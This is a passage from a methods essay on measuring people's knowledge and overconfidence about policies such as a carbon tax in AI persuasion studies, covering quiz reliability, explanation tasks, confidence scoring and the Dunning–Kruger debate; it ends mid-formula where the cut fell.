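Researchers usually report a battery's reliability as Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is higher when people who get one question right also tend to get the others right, and when there are more questions. Very roughly, it is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between people rather than noise. Delli Carpini and Keeter's five questions had an alpha of 0.71, and their 13- and 17-question versions had alphas of 0.83 and 0.87. A four-question civics scale had an alpha of 0.68. By the standard formula for shortening a test, three questions of the same quality as Delli Carpini and Keeter's five would have an alpha of about 0.6.

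Policy quizzes may be less reliable at the same length, because people pick up policy facts piecemeal. Someone may have heard that households get money back from the carbon tax without knowing who pays the tax. But a high alpha can also mislead, because five near-identical questions about the household payments would produce highly correlated answers while measuring almost no other knowledge of the policy. In persuasion studies, low reliability tends to make a moderating effect look smaller than it is.

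### How closely self-ratings track quiz scores

Researchers could replace the quiz with a single self-rating if people judged their own knowledge accurately. The largest body of evidence on whether they do comes from consumer research. Jay Carlson and three colleagues combined studies from 1980 to 2007 in a meta-analysis, *Objective and subjective knowledge relationships* (2009). *How objective and subjective knowledge affect insurance choices* (Kuusela, Spence and Paul, 2017) reports that the meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.37 between tested and self-rated knowledge, with a range from −0.15 to 0.68.

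A correlation of 0.37 is low enough that many people will be like Ben. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 38 of every 100 people in the top half for self-rated knowledge will be in the bottom half for tested knowledge. Noise in the quiz causes part of this mismatch. The quiz has a reliability of 0.71, and a perfectly reliable one would raise the correlation to about 0.44, but the two measures would still be far from interchangeable.

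*What do you know?*, a press summary of the meta-analysis, reports that self-rated knowledge matched tested knowledge more closely for products than for services and health. The match was also closer when people compared themselves with an expert rather than an average person. A carbon tax is more like a health plan than a motorcycle, because few people can try one and learn that they misunderstood it.

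Surveys on politics and science find somewhat stronger relationships. Rapeli's *Self-assessments of political sophistication* compared Finns' self-ratings in 2020 with their scores on 12 political questions and found a "fairly strong association" overall. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* found a correlation of 0.47 between self-rated understanding of science and tested knowledge among the British public. It also found signs of a small group with low scores and high self-ratings, which the overall correlation hides.

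Rapeli's results fit the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who know least overrate themselves most. But estimates of how common it is vary across political surveys. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* reports that it hardly appeared among 1,985 American students who rated their political knowledge and took a 42-question test. These surveys all concern politics or science in general, where people have had years of conversations and exams to learn how their knowledge compares with others'. They have had less feedback on an unfamiliar policy, so I expect their self-ratings to match their test scores less closely.

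The correlation between self-rated and tested knowledge seems to be weakest for knowledge of AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) pooled three correlations from samples totalling 2,765 people and got 0.055, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.16. Three results are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that people's ratings of their own AI knowledge barely predict how they would do on a test of it.

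### Looking up the answers

Participants take AI persuasion experiments online, where nobody can see what else is on their screens. Style and Jerit (2020) summarise randomised comparisons in which people who took a survey online looked up more answers than people who took it with an interviewer present. In one, published by Scott Clifford and Jennifer Jerit in 2014, 11 percent of online respondents admitted browsing the web during the survey, against 1 percent of in-person respondents. In a Danish national sample the same year, 22 percent admitted getting outside help with political knowledge questions.

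The share of respondents who look up answers varies a lot between samples. *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys* (Clifford and Jerit, 2016) reports that about 7 percent of a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, admitted looking up answers, compared with 24 to 41 percent in several student samples. People may not always admit it, but browsing records from a German online panel showed that 23 percent of respondents looked something up, which is within the range of these self-reports. At most 12 percent did so on any single question, so most people who cheated did not cheat on every question.

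Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) found that looking up answers makes knowledge scores less valid, but the German data provide only limited evidence that this cheating distorts the conclusions researchers draw from those scores. In persuasion experiments, looking up answers can also affect the conversation that follows. If Carla takes the quiz before her conversation and looks up where the carbon tax revenue goes, she gets a score she hasn't earned and learns a fact she can use against the chatbot a few minutes later.

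Clifford and Jerit also tested remedies and found that asking people to commit in advance to answering without help is among the most effective. A German–American comparison found that prompts discouraging cheating can work very well. Other designs set a time limit, or include a question so obscure that a right answer almost certainly came from a search. YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* proposes letting people say how certain they are of each answer, on the theory that people who can admit to being unsure have less reason to search. Paying people for right answers makes them try harder but also makes searching more tempting.

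Researchers developed most of these remedies for search engines, and chatbots weaken some of them. Searching for the details of an obscure tax proposal might take several minutes, whereas a chatbot can often answer within the time limit, and a participant who asks it on a phone leaves no trace in the survey software. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that 34 percent of participants from a popular online research platform said they had used large language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. In the same year, Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys and passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Neither study measured how often people paste quiz questions into a chatbot. Writing a paragraph is more work than picking one of four options, so the rate on quizzes may be lower than 34 percent, but the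 look-up rates of the 2010s may no longer hold.

### Facts, understanding and disputed keys

A participant can get a perfect score without understanding the policy. Someone may have memorised that the carbon tax revenue goes back to households in equal payments but not know why this leaves many people on low incomes better off. They tend to burn less fuel, so they pay less in tax than they get back. Knowing that reason is more useful than knowing the fact when a chatbot argues that the tax will hurt the poor. Conversely, a person who has forgotten every figure may still understand how the parts of a policy fit together.

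It's also unclear how many facts a voter needs. *An analysis of ANES items and their use in the construction of political knowledge scales* describes a long-running dispute between scholars who think people can make up for missing facts with cues, such as which politicians support a policy, and scholars who think people need some knowledge to use those cues properly. If cues are enough, a low quiz score may be a poor measure of whether someone can judge the chatbot's case.

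The answer key can be wrong or out of date, and experts sometimes disagree about it. If a quiz asks who pays the carbon tax, the legal answer is fuel suppliers, but an economist might well say households, because they bear most of the cost. The economist could be marked wrong under a strict key. Researchers can avoid such disputes by asking only about a policy's written rules, but then the quiz doesn't test knowledge of the policy's effects, which are mostly what chatbots and their listeners argue about.

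The answer to a quiz question can become contested even when it rests on a written rule. In 2010, surveyors asked whether children born in the United States to illegal immigrants automatically become citizens, and counted "yes" as correct under the Fourteenth Amendment. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that rejected this reading for many such children, and the question went to the courts. A respondent who answered "no" that year might have known nothing about the subject or might have been following it closely.

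## Measuring understanding by asking people to explain a policy

A perfect quiz score doesn't guarantee understanding, so researchers also use an *explanation task*, in which participants write a step-by-step explanation of how something works. Participants often rate their own understanding before and after writing. The quality of the explanation and the change in the self-rating are separate results, but they are easy to confuse.

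### Rating, explaining and rating again

A typical version has three steps:

1. Participants rate how well they understand several things, usually from 1 to 7.
2. They write an explanation of one of them. The instructions in Meyers and colleagues (2023), *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ask them to state "precisely how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain".
3. They rate their understanding again on the same scale.

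People usually rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil took this as evidence of an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency of people to think they understand how something works better than they can explain it.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil ran the task. They first taught participants to use a scale for rating their own understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote explanations of four. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. In two of the studies, self-ratings fell after explaining by about half a standard deviation,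 which is half the typical spread between people.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge much less for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. Later findings differ on film plots, but the illusion seems strongest for causes. Ben may therefore judge fairly well whether he knows the rate of the carbon tax but badly overrate how well he knows what the tax does.

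Ratings may drop partly because people change how they interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry sound. People may first rate their ability to use a thing and later their ability to explain its parts. In two of their three experiments, Meyers and colleagues told participants before both ratings that the question was about explaining the parts. First ratings for the same six devices were about half a point lower with that instruction than in the experiment without it, although the participants were different. Ratings still fell after the explanation.

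### Explaining a policy and listing reasons

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied the task to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After they explained two of the policies, their average rating for those two fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

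The team also measured how extreme people's opinions were, as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 at the midpoint to 3 at either end. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. People might soften an opinion because they are embarrassed by a poor explanation, so another 111 gave their opinions only afterwards, and their average was 1.19. Psychologists call a fall in extremity "moderation", which is unrelated to moderators of persuasion.

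The second experiment tested whether any hard thinking about a policy would have the same result. In it, 47 people explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their own positions. Ben can give "polluters should pay" as a reason to support a carbon tax without knowing who pays the tax. Opinions became less extreme among those who explained and did not change among those who gave reasons. However, the evidence for a difference between the two groups was weak, with a p-value almost exactly at the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

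A third experiment offered 92 people a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, turn down or donate to a campaign group. Among people with the strongest initial positions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

Larger studies have not reproduced the effect on opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran two close replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and a replication of the third with 343. Self-rated understanding fell again, but opinions became no less extreme, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. They also checked whether the estimated effects were large enough for the original samples to have had a reasonable chance of detecting them, and only one passed.

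Crawford and Ruscio did confirm an older finding that giving reasons for a belief strengthens it. Listing reasons is therefore a poor control task, because people who explain a policy can look moderate by comparison even if their views haven't changed.

*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three replications and extensions in Hong Kong with 5,139 people. Positions were more extreme when people explained what they understood of a policy, the opposite of the original result. The issues were more controversial and the city had recently been through serious political conflict, which may be why the result reversed rather than disappeared. FORRT's replication atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists both papers as failures to replicate Fernbach and colleagues and lists no successes.

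### Explaining something else

If Ben rates his understanding of the carbon tax at 6 on a seven-point scale, tries to explain it and then gives himself a 3, he seems to have discovered that he doesn't understand carbon taxes. Meyers and colleagues tested whether such a drop is specific to the topic explained. Their participants explained one of six things and then re-rated all six. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead. The table gives the average fall in self-rated understanding, in points on the same scale.

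| Experiment | The item people explained | The five items they didn't explain | All six items after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | No control group |
| 2: devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural phenomena and economic questions | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The economic questions in the third experiment were how legal immigration affects the US job market and how trade with China affects the average American. In all three experiments, ratings of the items that people hadn't explained fell at least as much as ratings of the one they had. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining has a larger effect on other topics, because the pattern varied from item to item. But because the drops were similar in size, the drop for one policy is a poor measure of ignorance about that policy.

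Some of the fall in ratings isn't caused by explaining, since people who only copied text also lowered theirs. More of it seems to be a general loss of confidence. Meyers and colleagues describe unpublished experiments by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining a flat tax lowered people's ratings of how well they understood merit pay for teachers. Ben's rating could therefore have dropped three points mostly because he felt less well-informed in general.

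In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson objects that re-rating six items on one page encourages people to compare them, whereas in the original procedure people re-rated each item right after explaining it. The objection is reasonable, but when people in Wilson's own experiment explained six devices and left another six unexplained, their ratings also fell more for the unexplained ones.

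Part of the drop may still be specific to the topic. A University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, concludes that failing to explain an item reveals gaps in what people know about it and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. The evidence for the first effect comes from comparing the drop with the quality of what people wrote, which requires scoring each explanation.

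### Scoring what people wrote

Researchers can calculate the drop without reading a single explanation, because it is only a change in self-rated knowledge. To get tested knowledge from the task, someone has to score the explanations against a key. Suppose Ben writes:

> Factories have to pay for the carbon they put out. That makes polluting expensive, so they buy cleaner machines and emissions go down. I don't know what happens to the money.

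A simple rubric breaks the policy into causal steps and gives a point for each one that the writer gets right.

| Step | What Ben wrote | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel suppliers pay a charge based on carbon dioxide | Factories pay | 0 |
| Suppliers pass most of the cost on in higher prices | Nothing | 0 |
| Higher prices lead households and firms to use less fossil fuel | Factories buy cleaner machines because polluting is expensive | ½ |
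| Burning less fossil fuel lowers emissions | Emissions go down | 1 |
| The government returns the revenue to households in equal payments | Doesn't know | 0 |
| The payment doesn't shrink when a household burns less, so saving fuel still pays | Nothing | 0 |

Ben scores 1.5 out of 6, but his self-rating may not fall, because he may think he explained the tax fairly well apart from the money. Anna's rating may not fall either, since she could explain the tax. Carla's may also stay the same, since she rated herself at 2 and has little room to go lower. All three would then have a drop of zero, despite very different explanation scores. The drop would also not show that Ben overestimated his understanding, because people lower their ratings only if they notice that something is missing.

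Some people rate their understanding higher after trying to explain something. In Wilson and Marsh's *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* (2023), 51 students explained five devices, and their average self-rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54. But 31 percent of the students rated their understanding of a flush toilet higher after explaining it, and 16 percent did so for a zipper.

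Wilson and Marsh also had coders count the causal links in each explanation. Students who produced fewer links lowered their ratings more, so the two measures are related. But the coders counted links whether or not they were accurate. By that method, Ben gets credit for at least three: the charge makes polluting expensive, the expense leads factories to buy cleaner machines, and the machines lower emissions. A link count measures how elaborate an explanation is, and an elaborate false explanation may be what keeps someone like Ben confident.

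### Whether scorers agree

Even with a rubric, scoring takes judgement. One coder might give Ben a full point for the third step because he understands that a higher cost changes behaviour, while another might give him nothing because he leaves out households. Wilson and Marsh had two coders score independently and then settle their differences by discussion. Researchers who do this also need to record how often the coders agreed before the discussion, because that rate indicates whether another pair would have reached similar scores.

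The percentage of agreement can be misleading when nearly everyone misses a step. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 85 percent of their decisions about one step. If each awards the point to half of the participants, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.70. If each awards it to only 10 percent, chance agreement is 82 percent and kappa is 0.17, so their agreement is barely better than chance. On an obscure policy, many steps will have award rates this low.

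Language models can score thousands of explanations cheaply. The Waterloo thesis used ChatGPT to rate explanation quality and found that people's self-ratings fell more when they had initially rated themselves well above the quality of their explanations. This held only for the items they explained, as the two-effects account predicts. The pattern suggests that the scores captured something real, but part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because the first self-rating is used to calculate both the drop in self-ratings and the gap between self-rating and explanation quality. Someone who happens to pick too high a number the first time will tend to have a large value for both.

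That correlation also doesn't show how closely ChatGPT's scores would match those of people who understand the subject. To find out, researchers can have experts score a random sample by hand and compare the results step by step. Getting the same scores from two runs of the model is not enough, because it can make the same mistake both times. The experts should not see the model's scores before giving their own, because they may be influenced by them.

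### Writing skill, effort and outside help

Scorers can agree with each other and still be measuring writing skill as well as knowledge. Someone who understands a policy but dislikes writing may give a short, vague answer, while a practised writer can make partial understanding sound complete. A rubric that lists specific steps helps because it gives no points for style. Controlling for answer length is riskier because people who know more also have more to write, so the adjustment would remove some of the differences in knowledge that researchers want to measure.

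Explaining a policy takes effort, so some people may quit before they can be scored. In the main study of Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018), *I know that I know nothing*, 41 percent of the people asked to explain how policies work failed to finish, compared with 25 percent of those asked to list reasons. If the people who quit are mostly those who can't explain anything, the remaining sample will look better informed than the original one. Unequal dropout also means that random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike, so some of the difference between them may come from who stayed.

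Participants can also get a chatbot to write the explanation. About a third of participants in the survey mentioned earlier had used language models on open-ended questions, and an explanation task is one such question. If Ben did this, he could get a high score without learning how little he knows. Easy access to AI answers may itself make people feel they understand more.

Choosing an explanation takes less effort than writing one. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, an international survey, asked people whether they could explain climate change, then had them choose the most widely accepted definition and explanation, each from three options. More than 70 percent said they could explain it, but only about 41 percent chose correctly. With this format, writing skill has little effect on scores and the answers don't need coders, but someone who guesses has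 a one in nine chance of getting both right. It also tests whether people can recognise a good explanation, which is easier than producing one.

### Explaining before a persuasive conversation

The explanation task measures people's understanding, but it can also act as a treatment that changes how they respond to persuasion. If Ben explains the carbon tax before talking to a chatbot, he may start the conversation rating his understanding at 3 instead of 6. He has also just rehearsed his beliefs about who pays, so he may have more counterarguments ready. In Humiston (2023), *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, people who explained a policy first changed their position less afterwards.

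If everyone in a study explains the policy first, comparing the chatbot group with the control group is still fair, because both have done the same task. But the result applies to people who have just tried to explain a policy, which hardly anyone does before opening a chatbot. The task could also distort the comparison between listeners. If it lowers Ben's confidence but not Anna's, it could shrink or widen the difference in how far their opinions move.

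Leaving a few days between the explanation and the conversation may not solve the problem. Wilson found that the fall in self-ratings partly persisted a week later, even for devices that participants hadn't seen before. Asking for the explanation after the conversation creates a different problem, because the chatbot may already have told Ben who pays the tax.

In a better design, everyone completes the self-rating and a short quiz at the start, and a randomly chosen half then explain the policy before the conversation. Researchers can compare the two halves to see whether explaining changed the persuasive effect. They can also compare explanation scores with quiz scores in the half that wrote explanations, and study how persuasion varies with quiz scores in the half that didn't.

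## Scoring the gap between what people know and what they think they know

Once researchers have a test score and a self-rating for the same person, they can work out how far apart the two are. "Overconfidence" can refer to several gaps of this kind, and a person can show one without the others. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three:

- *Overestimation* is believing that you did better than you did. Ben thinks he got five out of ten questions right, but he got three.
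- *Overplacement* is exaggerating how well you did compared with other people. Ben thinks he had the best score in the room, but half the room beat him.
- *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Ben says he is 90 percent sure that the carbon tax will add between 10 and 15 pounds to a monthly fuel bill, but when he gives ranges like this, they contain the true figure only half the time.

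Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The last column of the table is positive when students overestimated how well they had done relative to the other person, and negative when they underestimated it.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
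|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores but still thought that others had done better. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people begin with an expectation, in this case a little over five out of ten. Afterwards they aren't certain how they did, so their estimate falls between that expectation and their impression of the quiz. They know even less about how others did, so their estimate for others stays closer to the original expectation, which is too high for a hard quiz.

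Most people would probably find a quiz on an obscure carbon tax hard. Researchers may therefore find that the public overestimates its knowledge if they ask people to estimate their own scores, but seems modest if they ask people to compare their knowledge with the average person's. Overprecision, or being too sure of one's estimates, depended less on difficulty. Students were about 90 percent confident in ranges that contained the actual score only 73 percent of the time, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy on quizzes of every difficulty.

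Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, measured all three forms in 973 Americans who judged whether short videos were AI-generated. Participants expected to get 62 percent right, and they did. Their average certainty in each judgment was 64 percent, also close to their accuracy. But they placed themselves 12.8 percentile points above their actual rank. Some of that gap may not be an error, because the question asked for their rank among American adults and the researchers compared the answer with their rank among participants. If people who join online studies are better than average at spotting AI videos, participants were right to place themselves above the middle of American adults.

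### Ten questions with a confidence rating each

Suppose a quiz has ten true-or-false statements about the carbon tax. After each answer, people state the chance that they are right, from 50 percent for a guess to 100 percent for certainty. Ben and another voter, Ella, get the same six answers right.

| Subject of the statement | Both answered | Ben's confidence | Ben's squared error | Ella's confidence | Ella's squared error |
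|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the tax to the government | Wrong | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Where the revenue goes | Right | 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Petrol | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Farm emissions | Wrong | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Fuel prices | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Yearly increases in the rate | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Who qualifies for payments | Wrong | 70% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.36 |
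| Imports | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Heating gas | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Refunds for exporters | Wrong | 80% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.36 |
| **Average** | **60% right** | **80%** | **0.294** | **80%** | **0.136** |

The simplest measure of the gap is average confidence minus accuracy. Ben and Ella both have 80 percent average confidence and 60 percent accuracy, so each has a gap of 20 percentage points.

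The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes the error on each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Ben was 90 percent sure that factories pay the tax, but he was wrong, so that answer adds 0.9², or 0.81. He guessed where the revenue goes, with 50 percent confidence, and was right, which adds 0.25. His average across all his answers is 0.294. Carla rates every answer at 50 percent, so she scores 0.25 however many she gets right. Ben would have scored better if he had done the same.

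People also get the best expected Brier score by reporting their confidence honestly. If Ella thinks she has a 70 percent chance of being right, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70 percent and 0.25 if she says 90 percent. Moore and Healy used a related rule to pay students up to two dollars for each set of predictions. However, the Brier score combines knowledge and self-assessment. Someone who knows every answer and is certain of each gets a perfect zero, while Carla gets 0.25 even though she judged her ignorance correctly.

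Ben and Ella's scores differ because Ella is more confident when she is right. Her confidence averages 95 percent on right answers and 57.5 percent on wrong ones, while Ben's averages 80 percent on both. Psychologists call the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*. It could matter when a chatbot corrects some of a listener's mistakes but also makes some false claims. Ella has reason to give way where she is wrong and stand firm where she is right, while Ben will defend his wrong answers as strongly as his right ones. A study that records only the gap would miss this difference.

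Ten questions are too few to measure sensitivity well, since one lucky guess can change the result. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 current and former students 90 picture puzzles with two possible answers each, and had them rate their confidence after every answer. The team summarised each person's ratings as *meta-d′*, which is how good someone would have to be at the puzzles to produce those ratings if they had perfect insight into the information behind their answers.

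People who were worse at the puzzles were also worse at telling when they were right, with a correlation of 0.66 between performance and meta-d′. This is unsurprising, because someone who can't work out an answer has little to judge it by. The team also divided meta-d′ by ability at the puzzles to get *metacognitive efficiency*, which had no clear relationship with performance. Researchers who use meta-d′ as a moderator will therefore partly be measuring tested knowledge a second time.

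A rating for each answer also cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. When a question has two options, being too sure of an answer means both expecting too many points and being too certain of a belief. Moore and Healy suggest asking people how they did on the whole quiz instead, which reduces the overlap. A single question at the end, such as "How many of the ten did you get right?", would measure Ben's overestimation, but not his sensitivity.

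### How firm confident errors are

People generally have some awareness of what they know about politics. *Replication Data for: Self-Awareness of Political Knowledge* (Graham, 2019) describes a study that asked Americans 24 factual questions and how certain they were of each answer. More certain respondents were more often right, even about facts inconvenient for their own party. When people were wrong, they usually described the answer as a low-certainty guess. Many people with low quiz scores therefore resemble Carla more than Ben.

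Even people who say they are certain of a falsehood may not believe it very firmly. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, reports five surveys that asked people the same questions again later. Respondents who had been 100 percent certain of a wrong answer gave it an average probability of about 75 percent the second time, compared with about 95 percent among those who had been 100 percent certain of a right answer. The pattern was similar for false statements on uncontroversial topics, such as that electrons are larger than atoms.

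Graham concludes that most of these confident errors are inferences people make on the spot. A person who is asked who pays a carbon tax may reason that factories pollute, so factories must pay, and briefly feel sure. On another day they might think of petrol stations and feel less sure. Measuring confidence only once will therefore put some people in Ben's group who wouldn't be there a month later.

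High confidence usually indicates a stable belief when the answer is right, but often doesn't when it is wrong. If a chatbot easily persuades people who are confidently wrong, they may never have been as confident as they said. Better instructions reduce this problem. Graham had respondents read four short descriptions of a person answering a question about petrol prices and guess how certain that person was, then told them which rating was appropriate and why. The exercise took 60 to 90 seconds and made confident wrong answers about 40 percent more stable.

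### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Researchers can also look for inflated self-ratings without asking people how confident they are. In an *overclaiming* test, which Delroy Paulhus and colleagues described in 2003, people say which items on a list they are familiar with. Some of the items are invented, so anyone who claims to know them must be mistaken or exaggerating.

For a carbon tax study, the list might contain eight real terms, such as "border adjustment", and four invented ones, such as "reverse emission credit". Suppose Anna claims to know seven real terms and no invented ones, Ben claims six real and three invented, and Carla claims two real and none invented. Ben claims to know 75 percent of each kind, so his answers don't distinguish real terms from invented ones. If the researchers had listed only real terms, Ben would have looked almost as well informed as Anna.

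Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported in 2015 that people who rated their knowledge of personal finance highly were more likely to overclaim, saying they were familiar with invented financial terms such as "annualized credit". In another experiment, people who had just taken an easy geography quiz claimed to know more nonexistent places than people who had taken a hard one. Feeling knowledgeable therefore seems to be one cause of overclaiming.

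But people may also tick an invented term because it sounds like a real one, or because they are ticking boxes without reading. With four invented terms, one careless click changes someone's rate by 25 percentage points. The test also can't show how far a person overestimates their knowledge, because people mark which terms are familiar rather than predict a quiz score. It works better as a check on self-ratings than as a replacement for the quiz.

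### Why low scorers seem to overrate themselves most

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning published the finding now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. People in the bottom quarter on a logic test scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. People in the top quarter underestimated themselves, but by less. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it, so people who lack the skill can't see that they lack it. By this account, Ben overestimates his understanding of the carbon tax because he doesn't know enough to notice his mistakes.

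Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, proposed a simpler explanation that combines *regression to the mean* with a general tendency for people to think they are better than average. Regression to the mean happens when two measures are imperfectly correlated, so that people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other.

To see how these combine, suppose that everyone, skilled or not, judges their own percentile by the same rule:

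estimated percentile = 60 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

Someone at the 12th percentile guesses 49, which is 37 points too high, and someone at the 88th guesses 71, which is 17 points too low. This pattern looks like the Dunning–Kruger effect, although poor performers in this example have no special lack of insight. Krueger and Mueller found that the errors in their data were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either regression to the mean or the better-than-average tendency.

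Noise in the test also makes low scorers look more overconfident than they are, because some of them scored low through bad luck. If Anna misreads two questions, her score falls and her apparent overestimation rises by the same amount. McIntosh and colleagues avoided this by using one set of puzzles to rank people by skill and another to calculate their errors in self-assessment. Less skilled people still overrated their rank more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and overrating.

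Their further analysis attributed this pattern almost entirely to differences in performance. Differences in sensitivity and average confidence had little influence and tended to reduce it. Performance plays a large role partly because researchers subtract it to calculate the error, which is the critics' point. After allowing for how often people were right, McIntosh and colleagues found that poor performers were less confident than good ones, but not by enough to match the difference in their scores.

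The limits of the scale have a similar effect. Someone who scores 98 out of 100 can guess at most 2 points too high but can easily guess 10 too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, had 665 economics students in Moscow predict their exam grades. A model containing only random errors and limits at each end of the scale closely reproduced the pattern, so they conclude that the pattern needs no psychological explanation. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a model can fit without a psychological cause even when one exists, and the size of the random errors itself measures how well students judge their work.

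In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed two tests that regression and the better-than-average tendency don't distort. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) explains and applies them. If people with low ability judge themselves especially badly, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the overall trend, and the link between ability and self-estimates should get stronger as ability rises. Gignac and Zajenkowski found neither pattern for general intelligence. Hofer and colleagues tested 281 people on four kinds of intelligence. The traditional comparison of quarters showed low scorers judging themselves especially badly on three of them, but the newer tests gave this effect some support only for verbal intelligence. Most participants were university students, so the study included few people with very low scores.

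Defenders of the original account have several replies. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that the even scatter in the 2020 data probably came from how the researchers recoded people's self-assessments. Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people in each. They compared two versions of a statistical model, and the results for both grammar and logic supported the idea that low performers are less able to tell whether their answers are right. In an experiment in the 1999 paper, poor performers also rated their earlier test results lower after a short lesson in logic, a change that regression alone doesn't easily explain.

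These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. McIntosh and colleagues also found that poor performers were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did not find that this caused them to overrate themselves. Both sides can accept that low scorers overestimate more on average, so people like Ben do exist. It is still unclear how much of their overestimation comes from a special lack of insight.

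Studies of political knowledge disagree on whether the people who know least overestimate their knowledge most. PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* reports a study in which the gap between perceived and actual knowledge was widest among the lowest scorers. Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, found little sign of this effect in a survey of American students. The students did badly on the test but also gave themselves modest ratings. According to PsyPost, students who took the test before rating themselves gave about the same ratings as those who took it afterwards.

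Political identity can also change self-ratings. *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes a study in which people with moderately low political expertise rated their knowledge higher when researchers drew attention to party identity. Asking participants about their party just before they rate their knowledge could therefore create some of the overestimation that a persuasion study measures.

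Using a chatbot during the test may change the pattern again. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems with a language model's help. In the first experiment, 246 people improved their scores by about 3 points but still overestimated them by about 4. The tendency for low scorers to overestimate more than others became weaker or disappeared. If participants secretly use a chatbot on a policy quiz, researchers may no longer be able to tell who overestimates their own unaided knowledge.

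### Why subtraction is a weak measure

Researchers often calculate an overestimation score by subtracting tested knowledge from self-rated knowledge. If the two use different scales, such as 1 to 7 for the self-rating and 0 to 10 for the quiz, researchers usually standardise both first, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The average overestimation score is then always zero, even if nearly everyone thinks they know more than they do. A positive score means only that someone stands higher among the participants on self-rated knowledge than on tested knowledge.

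The resulting score is also noisy. When the two measures have equal variances and unrelated errors,

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation)

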